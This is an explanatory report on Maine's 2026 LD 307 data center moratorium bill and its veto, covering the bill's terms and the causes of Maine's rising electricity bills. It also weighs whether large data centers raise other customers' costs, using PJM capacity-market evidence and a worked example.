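# Electricity Prices, Grid Reliability and Local Opposition Behind Maine's 2026 Data Center Moratorium Bill

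## What would LD 307 have done, and what kind of data center was it aimed at?

LD 307 was a Maine bill that would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting or approving applications for large data centers until November 1, 2027, and would have set up a council to study them in the meantime. The House and Senate gave it final approval on April 14, 2026. Maine's legislature was the first in the US to pass a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

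Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, so it never became law. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills), she called a moratorium appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, at a closed paper mill in Jay. Five days after the veto, she created her own study body, the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, by executive order. The council had released a draft report by December 4, according to *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections* (Budion, 2026).

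Maine had no large data centers at the time. The bill's supporters worried that future ones could raise electricity bills, strain the grid, use a lot of water, and involve deals that residents would hear about too late.

### Data centers and the effect of AI

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses networked computers called servers, which store, process and send data. The electricity the servers use ends up as heat, so a data center also needs cooling equipment. A hospital or university may run a small one for its own use, while companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run enormous ones and rent out computing power over the internet.

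AI has pushed up the size of data centers because of the chips it runs on. Ordinary servers mostly use general-purpose processors, while AI systems rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and draw a lot of power. Juliet Homer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research center, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) that a single AI rack draws 50 to 120 kilowatts or more. Developers need many such racks for training, the long computation that produces an AI model from large sets of data, and more for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

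Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that data centers used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and projected 11.8 percent for 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. They based their figures on equipment shipments and the power draw of each device. When they varied single assumptions, the result changed most with how much power AI servers use when running models for users, including the time they spend idling.

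### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

People often confuse two units that recur throughout the argument over LD 307. A megawatt (MW), or 1,000 kilowatts, measures power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the total electricity used over a period. A data center that draws a steady 20 MW uses 20 MWh in an hour and 480 MWh in a day. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 MWh.

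The power a customer draws is its load. Grid planners care about megawatts because the wires and power plants must be able to handle the highest load of the year, even if it lasts only an hour. Households pay mostly for energy, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), each a thousandth of a megawatt-hour.

### The text the legislature passed

LD 307 began the session as a concept draft, a placeholder with little more than a title. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, the text lawmakers passed, replaced that draft completely. It is three pages long and has three parts: a pause on approvals, a council and a small sum of money.

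The pause would have applied to municipalities, state agencies and "quasi-independent" state entities, which are public bodies set up by the state to operate with some independence from it. Before November 1, 2027, none of them could have accepted an application for a data center with a load of 20 MW or more, or issued a permit, certificate or other approval to develop, build or operate one. The clause would have overridden any other law, so a town that wanted a data center could not have used its zoning powers to allow one. Developers also could not have filed applications during the pause to get permits the day it ended.

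LD 307 would have banned approvals, not construction itself. The difference hardly matters for a new project, since nobody builds a 20 MW facility without permits, but it mattered a great deal for one already partway through. The Jay developers held several permits when Mills wrote her veto letter, and under LD 307 they would have been stuck at the next one they needed. The adopted text had no exemptions. A competing version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* with the letter B, would have let state regulators exempt advanced projects that met a list of conditions, but it was not adopted.

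Utilities are not on the list of bodies the pause would have bound, so on a plain reading, a power company could have kept negotiating to supply a data center that no town was allowed to approve.

LD 307 defined a data center broadly, as any facility, freestanding or inside a larger building, that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information and uses environmental control equipment (in practice, cooling) to keep that equipment working. AI does not appear in the final definition, although Representative Melanie Sachs, the Freeport Democrat who sponsored the bill, had presented it in February as a measure about AI data centers. A cloud company's server hall or a university's research cluster would have counted just as an AI campus would, provided it was big enough.

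The pause would have ended automatically on November 1, 2027, roughly eighteen months after the vote, unless lawmakers passed a new law to extend it.

### Who would have fallen under the 20 MW line

Because the definition was so loose, the threshold almost entirely determined which projects the bill covered. Homer's slides for the Advisory Council give typical sizes for several kinds of data center, which can be compared with the threshold.

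| Kind of data center | Typical power | Under LD 307 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge site (small, close to its users) | 0.1 to 5 MW | Free to proceed |
| Small enterprise site (one organization's own) | 1 to 5 MW | Free to proceed |
| Large enterprise site | 20 to 60 MW | Paused |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 5 to 100 MW or more | Depends on size |
| Hyperscale cloud site | 100 MW or more | Paused |

The bill's 20 MW threshold is low by national standards. Alexander Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another federal research center, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) in August that people use "data center" for both a 2 MW building and a 5,000 MW campus. New York's governor later ordered a moratorium that starts at 50 MW and exempts facilities mainly serving manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Maine's bill had no such exemptions.

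Still, a facility that drew 20 MW in every hour of the year would use as much electricity as about 26,500 Maine households, or one in every 28 in the state. That is 175,200 MWh a year (20 MW × 8,760 hours). According to the US Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, Maine had 742,549 residential customers in 2024, and they used an average of 550 kWh a month, or 6.6 MWh a year each. On the same basis, one AI rack at 120 kilowatts uses as much electricity as about 160 Maine homes.

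Conversions into "homes" depend heavily on how much electricity each home is assumed to use. Homer's slides equate 20 MW with about 15,000 homes, which implies about 970 kWh a month per household, far more than the average in Maine. Neither figure is wrong, but readers who see both in the Maine debate may think that someone has made a mistake.

The 175,200 MWh figure is also a maximum, and data centers rarely run at full capacity. Smith and colleagues note that the power a developer requests from the grid normally includes a safety margin, and servers draw less when they have less to do. A 20 MW site that averaged 80 percent of its maximum would use about 140,000 MWh a year, as much as about 21,000 Maine households.

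The gap between maximum and actual draw matters because the adopted text never defined "load". It could have meant the most a site would ever draw, the amount in its contract with the utility, or what it used at the start. The text also did not specify whether two neighboring 15 MW buildings with one owner counted as one data center or two. Amendment B had addressed this by combining the load at a single site, or on adjoining parcels under common ownership or control.

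The question mattered to at least one developer. LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota company, planned a data center at the former Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine. It had an agreement for 24 MW of supply on top of the 2 MW already in its building, and had talked of growing to 50 MW. Asked about a 20 MW limit, its vice chair, Herb Zien, told The County, in *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*, "We can live with that, I think." Zien evidently assumed that the company could contract for more than 20 MW and comply by using less, but the bill's text did not settle whether it could. LD 307 might have capped the size of a project like this one, whereas it would have blocked a hyperscale campus entirely.

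### The council and its $95,000

The second part of the bill would have created the Maine Data Center Coordination Council, which was the original idea. The bill had no moratorium when Sachs (2026) introduced it in *Testimony of Representative Melanie Sachs introducing LD 307*, and she told the committee that the council was "not about accelerating or discouraging development". She wanted the state to look at the effects on ratepayers (everyone who pays a utility's regulated rates, from households to factories), the grid and host towns before anyone had locked in commitments.

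The final text gave the council eight tasks:

- review what other states had considered or passed;
- evaluate forecasts of electricity demand, and what data centers would mean for reliability in Maine and New England;
- find ways to protect ratepayers, such as rules that assign grid costs to the customer who causes them, impact fees, or requirements to cut use when the grid is short;
- check how existing state programs and financial tools apply to data centers;
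- assess water use, emissions, land use and other effects on host communities;
- consider what information developers should have to share, and the use of nondisclosure agreements, contracts that stop officials from revealing a developer's identity or plans;
- offer guidance to towns weighing a proposal;
- recommend who in government should do what, and by when, once a developer comes asking.

The state's energy commissioner would have chaired the council, with 13 other members from state agencies, utilities, towns, the Wabanaki Alliance (which represents tribal interests), an environmental group and a labor union. No member had to know how to design or run a data center, though Amendment B had added a seat for someone who did. The council would have had to meet at least five times, take public comment on its draft findings and report by February 1, 2027, leaving lawmakers nine months to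 act before the pause ended.

The bill provided a one-time $95,000 to hire technical help and facilitators. That is a small budget for a study meant to cover regional power markets, water, land use and municipal law, though the agencies expected to absorb their own staff costs.

### Who runs Maine's electricity system

The state's energy agencies and utilities would have held six of the council's 14 seats, counting the chair. One of the six would have gone to a representative of the utilities owned by towns and cooperatives. The two big investor-owned utilities, Central Maine Power in the south and center of the state and Versant Power in the north and east, own the wires and deliver the power. The Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates them and sets their rates. The Public Advocate, a state office, represents ratepayers before the PUC and the legislature. The Department of Energy Resources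 (DOER) handles state energy policy and planning.

ISO New England, a nonprofit under federal oversight, operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for all six New England states, but it has no say over where a data center goes. Large data centers usually connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, as the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) heard in July. Transmission falls mainly under federal regulators, while LD 307 dealt with permits, which Maine clearly controlled.

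### How much there was to pause

Maine had eight data centers in December 2025, all of them small, according to the industry database Data Center Map, cited in The Maine Monitor's *Maine treads lightly amid AI data center expansion*. The state surely has more server rooms than that, since organizations there commonly run small facilities on their own premises. LD 307 would not have covered facilities like these.

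In the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee* (2026), given on February 5, legislative liaison Caroline Colan similarly said that development pressure in Maine "remains modest compared to other regions". The department backed the bill because this gave the state time to work out its policy before many developers arrived. But at that point the bill proposed only the council. Nothing in the testimony supports a moratorium, and if Maine could finish its study before developers arrived in numbers, it is hard to see why it needed one.

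The bill's supporters answered that developers were already arriving. On the day of final passage, the Maine House Democrats' *Legislature sends bill establishing temporary pause on data centers to governor's desk* cited high-profile projects in Sanford and Jay that had come to light in recent weeks. In December, the Loring plan was already moving ahead, and Lewiston's city council had just rejected a 24 MW proposal, which would also have been slightly above the bill's threshold.

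Heather Sanborn, Maine's Public Advocate, told The Maine Monitor in December that nothing related to data centers had affected the state's electricity prices so far. She attributed rising energy costs in the state largely to volatile natural gas prices and the expense of cleaning up after storms.

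## Why were Maine's electricity bills already high and rising?

A typical household served by Central Maine Power (CMP) paid about $157 a month for electricity in October 2026, up from about $91 six years earlier. Natural gas prices caused most of the largest part of that increase, and storm repairs, transmission lines and payments for solar power caused most of the rest. Maine had no large data centers, so they did not contribute to the increase. Supporters of LD 307 still cited electricity bills, arguing that people already struggling to pay them could not afford the risk of another increase.

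### What a household pays for

The $91 and $157 figures come from the Maine Office of the Public Advocate's *Behind the Bill* (2026), which breaks down the bill of a CMP customer who uses 550 kWh a month, the Maine average. The supply charge pays the companies that generate the power. Delivery charges pay for distribution (local poles, wires and crews), transmission (high-voltage lines) and public programs. The largest program charge is called "stranded costs", which in Maine mostly means the cost of solar power the state has chosen to support.

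| Part of the monthly bill | October 2020 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | $40 | $70 | +$30 |
| Distribution | $28 | $47 | +$18 |
| Transmission | $20 | $29 | +$9 |
| Stranded costs | $0.35 | $9 | +$9 |
| Efficiency and low-income programs | $2.70 | $2.30 | −$0.40 |
| Total | $91 | $157 | +$66 |

The whole bill rose 72 percent, from 16.6 to 28.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

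Ordinary inflation accounts for about $27 of the $66 increase. A $91 bill in 2020 would have risen to about $118 in 2026 if it had followed the federal Consumer Price Index. After adjusting for inflation, the bill still rose by about a third. The table's rows already include the $27 of inflation, which is most relevant to distribution, where labor and equipment costs tend to follow the wider economy.

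Versant Power's customers have seen most of the same trends, though the dollar amounts differ and storm costs have weighed less on their rates.

### Was Maine's electricity the most expensive in the country?

In August 2026, Maine households paid an average of 32.11 cents per kWh for electricity, the second-highest price of any state, according to JouleIO's *Electricity Rates by State 2026* (2026), which republishes data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Hawaii's average was the highest, at 47.18 cents, and Massachusetts ranked just below Maine. The national residential average that month was 18.16 cents, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

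Maine's residential price was therefore the highest in the 48 contiguous states that month, but its rank was different in other months. Canary Media reported that only five states had higher residential prices in November 2025. *Electricity prices by state* (2026), another copy of the federal data, ranks Maine seventh in March 2026, at 28.32 cents. With businesses and factories included, Maine wasn't among the three most expensive contiguous states in August, though the trade publisher EUCI reported that it had been third in February, at 26.67 cents.

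The ranks vary partly because the EIA calculates price by dividing the money utilities collect by the kilowatt-hours they sell. Maine customers pay part of their bill as a flat monthly charge, so the average price per kilowatt-hour rises when they use less, even if no rate has changed.

Annual averages are steadier. In 2024 Maine's residential price averaged 24.29 cents per kilowatt-hour, below the New England average of 27.68 cents and down from 27.42 cents in 2023, according to the EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector, by State*. The Portland Press Herald's *Federal data suggests Maine had the highest electricity hike last year* (2025) covered EIA data in which Maine's residential price rose 36 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, more than in any other state. State officials objected that the figure overstated what people were paying, and they had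 a point, because the comparison started in an unusually cheap year.

Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports in *Electricity Prices in Maine* that the state's residential prices rose 77 percent between 2021 and 2026. A study by the consumer group PowerLines, cited by EUCI, found a national increase of nearly 30 percent since 2021. The two groups may have measured the increase somewhat differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

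### Natural gas and the standard offer

Natural gas power plants generate about half of the electricity New England uses (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Their effect on prices is larger than their share of generation because of how the wholesale market works.

Generators offer to sell electricity at a given price. ISO New England accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone. That offer usually comes from a gas plant, so buyers pay the gas plant's price even for nuclear and wind power.

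An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. If gas goes up by $1 per million Btu, the plant's fuel cost rises by about $7 per MWh, or 0.7 cents per kWh. As a rough estimate, that would add almost $4 to the monthly bill of a home using 550 kWh, assuming gas plants set the price in every hour.

Most households don't see this right away. The Maine Data Center Advisory Council heard in July that about 90 percent of Maine's residential customers buy their power through the standard offer, the default supply price. Suppliers bid for these customers, usually in the fall, and the winning bids set the price for the following calendar year. The State of Maine's *Electricity Prices* gives the recent history. The last column shows the cost of 550 kWh at CMP's price.

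| Period | CMP, cents per kWh | Versant's Bangor Hydro District, cents per kWh | CMP supply cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-July 2023 | 17.6 | 16.4 | $97 |
| Mid-July to December 2023 | 16.6 | 15.4 | $91 |
| January to June 2024 | 10.8 | 10.8 | $60 |
| July to December 2024 | 10.6 | 10.3 | $58 |
| 2025 | 10.6 | 10.6 | $58 |
| 2026 | 12.7 | 13.0 | $70 |

Supply was much more expensive in 2023 than in 2026. Gas prices had risen sharply in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and this raised the 2023 standard offer price on Maine bills. The Public Advocate's comparison starts in October 2020, when supply cost only 7.3 cents, so it makes the trend look smoother than it was. Supply prices rose steeply, fell by about 40 percent and then started to rise again.

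The 2026 increase added about $11 a month for CMP customers and for Versant customers in the Bangor area, and $16 for those in Versant's northern district in Aroostook County. The PUC, which oversees the bidding, linked the increase to rising natural gas prices across the country.

The Maine Department of Energy Resources reached a similar conclusion about the longer trend. Six days after testifying on LD 307, it presented a study of the price increases. Its *Electricity Prices Webinar* (2026) lists natural gas, storm costs, aging infrastructure and inflation as the main causes.

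### Storms, poles and high-voltage lines

Storms account for about two-thirds of the increase in CMP's distribution charge. The utility's base rates already include some money for storm repairs. When repairs in a bad year cost more than that, CMP recovers the difference from customers later, sometimes long after the power comes back. These extra storm costs added 90 cents a month to a typical bill in October 2020 and $13 a month in October 2026.

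The rest of the distribution increase reflects higher spending by the utility and higher costs for labor and supplies.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), not the state, regulates transmission rates. The six New England states share the cost of the regional network, so Mainers pay for some work outside Maine, and customers elsewhere help pay for work inside it. The charge is updated each year under a formula and can change substantially. CMP customers paid 3.6 cents per kWh in October 2020, 3.2 cents in 2024 and 5.3 cents in October 2026.

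The Maine Office of the Public Advocate attributes the rise to utilities replacing old equipment and earning high profits on the replacements. A utility that builds a line charges customers for its cost over many years, plus a return for investors at a rate FERC approves. Building more therefore earns the utility more profit, and a higher approved return increases what customers pay for each project.

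FERC has since ordered New England's utilities to lower those returns retroactively, after consumer advocates and state regulators challenged them. Maine customers stood to get back $130 million, but the utilities appealed (Erdenesanaa, 2026, *$130M refund to Maine customers in limbo as electric utilities appeal order*). The Public Advocate's office expects transmission rates to fall in 2027, perhaps dramatically, if the order is upheld.

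### Central Maine Power's 2026 rate case

A utility that wants to raise its distribution rates needs approval from the Maine Public Utilities Commission. The commission dismissed CMP's previous request in 2025. Its *2025 Annual Report* says that rate plans must include strong accountability and customer protections.

CMP returned on April 17, 2026, three days after the legislature gave LD 307 its final approval, with a request for $189 million in additional revenue. That included $69.3 million through temporary rates starting in July, according to Budion's *CMP’s latest proposed rate increase tempered by mild storm season* (2026). The company nonetheless announced the plan as a cut, in a statement titled *CMP Proposes to Reduce Customer Bills Beginning in July* (Central Maine Power, 2026).

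Both descriptions were accurate. Customers were about to finish paying for a batch of storm repairs from 2023 and 2024, which would take $11 a month off the average household's bill. CMP's temporary rates would add back $7, for a net decrease of $4 a month from July. If the PUC approved the full request, the increase would grow to $18 a month in May 2027. After the same $11 reduction, the household would then pay $7 a month more than it had in April 2026.

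Rebecca Schultz of the Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group, called this a "canny maneuver" because customers were due the full $11 decrease with or without a rate case. Her description seems fair, since the decrease came entirely from charges for past storms expiring, and CMP's proposal reduced it from $11 to $4.

CMP said the temporary rates would pay for improvements already in service, such as substation work and covered wire that better withstands falling branches, and that customers could get refunds if the PUC later disagreed. The full plan included stronger poles, more tree trimming, and more than 35 new lineworkers to reduce the company's reliance on expensive out-of-state crews after storms. Public Advocate Heather Sanborn objected that CMP also wanted to increase its profits.

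The storm charges fell on July 1, but CMP customers were still paying $13 a month for storms in October.

Versant, by contrast, requested a 1.2 percent decrease, a little under $2 a month, and the Maine Office of the Public Advocate supported it, according to the office's *What We're Working On*.

### Payments for solar power

Solar support grew faster in percentage terms than any other part of the bill, from about 35 cents a month to $9. Almost all of that comes from community solar, which operates under a policy called net energy billing. A household or business subscribes to a share of a solar farm and gets credits on its electricity bill for the power that share produces. The utility recovers the cost of the credits from all its customers, including those who don't subscribe.

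The $9 charge is the program's gross cost and accounts for only about a seventh of the $66 increase. Solar farms have no fuel to buy, so when they run, the market needs less power from expensive plants and the wholesale price tends to fall. The Public Advocate's office thinks supply would probably have cost more without renewable energy, but it can't say how much more, so the program's net cost is unknown.

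Analysts differ on how much state renewable energy requirements have raised electricity prices. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, lists the cost of meeting them among the reasons prices rose in New England and New York, along with storms and natural gas. The Public Advocate's office found that the requirements had not been a significant driver in Maine so far. Its analysis is the better guide to electricity bills in Maine because Rhodium was describing several states at once, some with different rules.

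Maine closed the community solar program to new projects in 2025 and changed how it pays existing ones. The office expects the charge to fall slightly in January 2027.

### Spring 2026 and the war on Iran

Just before the Senate voted on LD 307 on April 8, Senator Mark Lawrence, a York Democrat, said rising gas and oil prices were already affecting Mainers and pushing up electricity prices. "We don't need to add an additional risk on energy costs for Mainers," he said, as quoted in Budion's *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (2026). The war on Iran had begun on February 28.

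The price of heating oil, which many Maine homes burn, was up in March, according to the Maine Office of the Public Advocate's *Current Residential Energy Pricing Index* (2026). That timing fits the war in the Persian Gulf as a cause, because oil trades on a world market and a war there can raise its price in Maine within days.

Lawrence's "gas" could mean gasoline or natural gas, but only natural gas has much to do with New England's electricity prices. In the same index, the March price of natural gas at Henry Hub, the main US benchmark, was lower than a month or a year before. Most American gas stays in North America, which partly insulates its price from events overseas, but Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) explains that growing exports of liquefied natural gas, which travels by ship, increasingly expose US buyers to international prices.

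The war could not have caused the increase in electricity prices that most households had seen by April. The PUC had accepted the bids for 2026 in November 2025, more than three months before the fighting began, and the CMP price was 12.72 cents per kWh in both February and March. Larger businesses were more exposed to the war's effects because their standard offer prices can change monthly.

Lawrence described the mechanism correctly, but it takes longer to affect household bills than the speech implied. By summer, the PUC had changed how it bought power, choosing to buy some of the 2027 supply early and the rest later to soften a potentially harsh increase, according to *Maine regulator splits electricity supply buy amid Iran war* (Horton, 2026). In July it locked in 20 percent of the power for CMP's homes and small businesses, 20 percent for Versant's Bangor area and 40 percent for Versant's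 northern district, according to *Standard Offer Bid Solicitations* (Maine Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

The rest of the bidding for CMP finished on November 17. An average CMP household will pay about $5 more a month from January 2027, at a supply price of roughly 13.6 cents per kWh. This time the PUC did say that conflict in Iran and Ukraine had affected natural gas prices, according to WGAN's *Standard offer rates to increase for Maine power customers in 2027* (2026). WGAN also reported an increase of about $2.30 for Versant customers, which must refer to the northern district because the PUC wasn't due to accept bids for the Bangor area until the next day (Andrews, *State approves higher standard offer rates for CMP and Versant’s Aroostook district*, 2026).

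### Did data centers elsewhere in New England raise prices?

Data centers probably have not raised Maine's electricity bills noticeably. Developers have built few large ones in New England, where land and power are expensive. ISO New England told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council that it expected little effect from large new customers before 2027 or 2028. Electricity demand in Maine and New England has fallen gradually over the past two decades, as factories closed, appliances became more efficient and homeowners put solar panels on their roofs. In August 2026, Maine's electricity sales were 6.3 percent lower than a year earlier, the steepest fall of any state, while national sales grew by 4.6 percent, according to the EIA.

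Data centers farther away may have had a small indirect effect on Maine's bills. Many of them run on power from gas plants that compete with New England's for fuel, and data center developers compete with utilities for some transformers and electricians. Nobody has estimated how much this has added to a Maine bill.

Lawmakers could find more worrying examples in Virginia, where average electricity prices rose 26.3 percent in the year to February 2026, and Ohio, where they rose 21.9 percent. EUCI noted that both states had seen data center building booms, which suggests a link but doesn't establish how much of the increase data centers caused. The Rhodium Group attributes the broader rise in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest to gas prices and capacity costs, the payments that keep enough power plants available for peak demand.

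## Would a large data center raise other customers' bills?

A large data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, as Wiser (2025) notes in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a presentation for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Bills rise if the data center pays less than it costs to serve, and fall if it pays more. The outcome depends heavily on cost allocation, the rules that determine which customers pay for a given grid cost, and on the wholesale market, where a big new buyer can raise the price for everyone.

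### Who pays for new wires

A data center that draws 20 MW or more may need its own substation, which steps high-voltage power down to a usable level, and sometimes stronger lines many miles away. The developer often pays for the substation. The cost of the distant lines is harder to assign because other customers use them too. A utility can describe them as reliability upgrades and spread the cost over everyone's rates, even if it would not have built them without the data center.

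Data centers have already raised other customers' bills on a large scale in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review supported by Google's charitable arm, cites an estimate that customers in seven PJM states took on $4.3 billion in costs in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centers.

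New England's states share the cost of regional transmission upgrades, so Mainers would pay only part of the cost of any that a Maine data center required. They would also pay part of the cost of those required by a data center in Massachusetts or Connecticut, where LD 307 would not have applied.

### Higher prices for energy and capacity

A data center also competes with other customers for electricity. Extra demand can require a more expensive power plant to run, which then sets the price for all buyers. Suppose New England is using 13,000 MWh in a given hour at $50 each, and a new data center adds 50 MWh and pushes the price to $50.50. The data center pays about $2,500 for its power, while the other customers together pay $6,500 more for power they were already using.

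Most households would notice the increase only when the standard offer was next renewed. A state regulator can't easily prevent this kind of increase by charging the data center more for wires, because the market price has gone up even though the data center has paid for its wires and power.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite data linking proximity to data centers with local wholesale electricity price increases of up to 20 percent, compared with places more than 150 miles away. Congested power lines are a likely reason, since they can keep cheap power from reaching the places where data centers cluster.

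Payments for capacity, which keep enough power plants available for peak demand, can rise much faster. If forecast peak demand grows faster than companies can build plants, the auction price rises for all capacity, including plants that have been running for decades.

### Stranded assets

Power lines and substations can last 40 or 50 years, and customers pay for them over decades. A data center might close after ten years, use less power than it promised or never open. The equipment built for it then becomes a stranded asset, and the remaining customers usually pay the rest of its cost.

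Any large factory poses this risk, as people in Maine's mill towns know. A data center's power use is harder to predict, even a few years ahead, because demand for AI could fall short of investors' expectations or chips could become much more efficient. Developers also propose the same project in several states, so a utility may plan for a data center that is built elsewhere.

Maine's customers are less exposed than Georgia's to the cost of unneeded power plants. CMP and Versant own wires and do not build plants, so the loss on an unneeded plant would fall mostly on its investors. Georgia Power builds its own plants, and about 80 percent of its new capacity will serve large loads, according to McHale and Wiseman's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026).

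### How a data center can lower bills

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Replacing a pole costs the same however much electricity its wires carry, so a utility that sells more electricity can cover its fixed costs at a lower price per kilowatt-hour. In Maine, sales have instead fallen, which spreads the cost of the wires over fewer kilowatt-hours.

A new data center can lower other customers' bills only if it costs less to serve than the average existing customer. It might easily do so if it connects where lines have spare capacity, but it might not if it needs new lines, new power plants and scarce transformers.

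Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe a study that found data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi had a neutral or favorable effect on other customers. In 2025, a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve, and the study projected that this surplus would reach $6.1 million by 2030. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also cite an estimate that each 1,000 MW of new data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose grid runs at about 45 percent of capacity on average.

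The reviewers then multiply this by the 10,000 MW of data centers that developers hope to connect there and suggest savings of more than 10 percent. That seems too optimistic. The first data centers can use the spare capacity, but the utility eventually has to build more, and an average of 45 percent is a poor guide to how much capacity is left on the hottest afternoon of the year.

### A 50 MW example

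A made-up case shows how easily the result changes. Suppose a 50 MW data center opens in the territory of a utility somewhat like CMP, with these assumptions:

- The data center averages 80 percent of its maximum draw, so it uses 350,400 MWh a year.
- The utility spends $100 million on upgrades to serve it. Repayment, investors' return, taxes and upkeep come to $12 million a year.
- The data center pays 2 cents per kWh toward the existing grid, or about $7 million a year, and causes no other delivery costs.
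- It also pays a share of the $12 million, year by year.
- The utility's other customers use 9 million MWh a year and pay whatever is left over.

If the data center pays a quarter of the upgrade, other customers pay the remaining $9 million but save $7 million on the existing grid, so their costs rise by $2 million a year. The last column below shows what each case would mean for a home using 550 kWh a month.

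| What happens | Other customers' yearly cost | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data center pays none of the upgrade | +$5 million | +$0.31 |
| It pays 25 percent | +$2 million | +$0.12 |
| It pays 50 percent | −$1 million | −$0.06 |
| It pays 100 percent | −$7 million | −$0.43 |
| It pays 100 percent, but wholesale power rises by $1 per MWh | +$2 million | +$0.12 |
| It agrees to pay 100 percent, then closes | +$12 million | +$0.73 |

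If nothing else changes, other customers would pay less if the data center covered more than about 42 percent of the upgrade's cost, and more if it covered less than that.

Even if the data center pays for the whole upgrade, a wholesale price increase of 78 cents per MWh would wipe out the benefit to other customers, and a larger increase would raise their bills. A single 50 MW site would probably raise the price by less than that in most hours, because it would add only about 0.4 percent to New England's typical demand. Twenty such sites could raise it by that much or more. People elsewhere in New England would also pay the higher wholesale price, without getting any of the $7 million.

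The closure case is the worst of the six, even though the data center had agreed to the most generous terms. A promise to pay over 30 years protects other customers only if the company stays in business or has put up money in advance.

These amounts come from one data center of moderate size and would not ruin a household, but PJM has had to plan for many more.

### What data centers added to capacity costs in PJM

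PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers have added to the cost of each capacity auction. It recalculates the auction with existing and forecast data centers removed from the demand forecast, then compares the result with the original cost.

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives a total of $23.1 billion over three auctions. After the next auction, in July 2026, the company's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that the total had reached $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges in the four auctions. The 2025 amounts in the table are those totals minus the amounts for the other three years. The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state study.

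| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Added by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The price for the year starting in June 2024 had been only $29. The drop in the last column after 2025 doesn't mean that the pressure eased, because Pennsylvania's governor had negotiated a price cap that held down the 2026 and 2027 results. Monitoring Analytics calculates that the 2027 total would have been $26.3 billion without the cap.

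Most of this money is for data centers that may never be completed. Unfinished data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027, according to an earlier Utility Dive report. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead to meet forecast demand, so its customers pay for that capacity even if the demand doesn't appear.

The estimates have weaknesses. Rerunning an auction without data centers assumes that power companies would have offered the same plants, though some might have closed old ones if they had expected less demand. The totals also overstate what customers pay. As Power Magazine reported, PJM pointed out that some utilities supply their own capacity or buy it under separate contracts, and the auction price doesn't affect the cost of that capacity.

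Still, data centers accounted for $10.48 per MWh, or 9 percent, of PJM's wholesale power cost in the first seven months of 2026 through capacity charges alone, according to Utility Dive (2026). For a home with Maine's average electricity use, that would come to a little under $6 a month.

Data centers do not account for all of the price increases in PJM. The average wholesale energy price there, which excludes capacity, rose 50 percent in 2025. Monitoring Analytics traced more than half of that increase to fuel and related supplies.

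A surge in demand could also raise the price of capacity for every customer in New England, because ISO New England runs a capacity market too. But demand in New England has been falling, whereas PJM is trying to serve the biggest cluster of data centers in the country. ISO New England is also moving from buying capacity three years ahead to buying it shortly before it is needed. That should make customers less likely to pay for capacity meant for data centers that are never built, though it would also give power companies less time to respond when data centers do get built.

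PJM's experience therefore supports having rules in place before demand arrives, but it is poor evidence that one 20 MW data center in Maine would noticeably raise anyone's bill.

### Did prices rise faster where demand grew?

Nationally, the pattern up to 2024 was the opposite of what LD 307's supporters feared. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared price changes in the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. It used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors included solar growth, dependence on gas and renewable energy requirements.

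States where electricity use grew 10 percent more had average prices about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, after inflation. The researchers think this is because utilities were mostly spending on replacing old equipment, and those in states where use grew faster could spread that cost over more sales. Faster growth also went with lower prices in all four earlier five-year periods they analyzed, but the link was statistically significant in only two.

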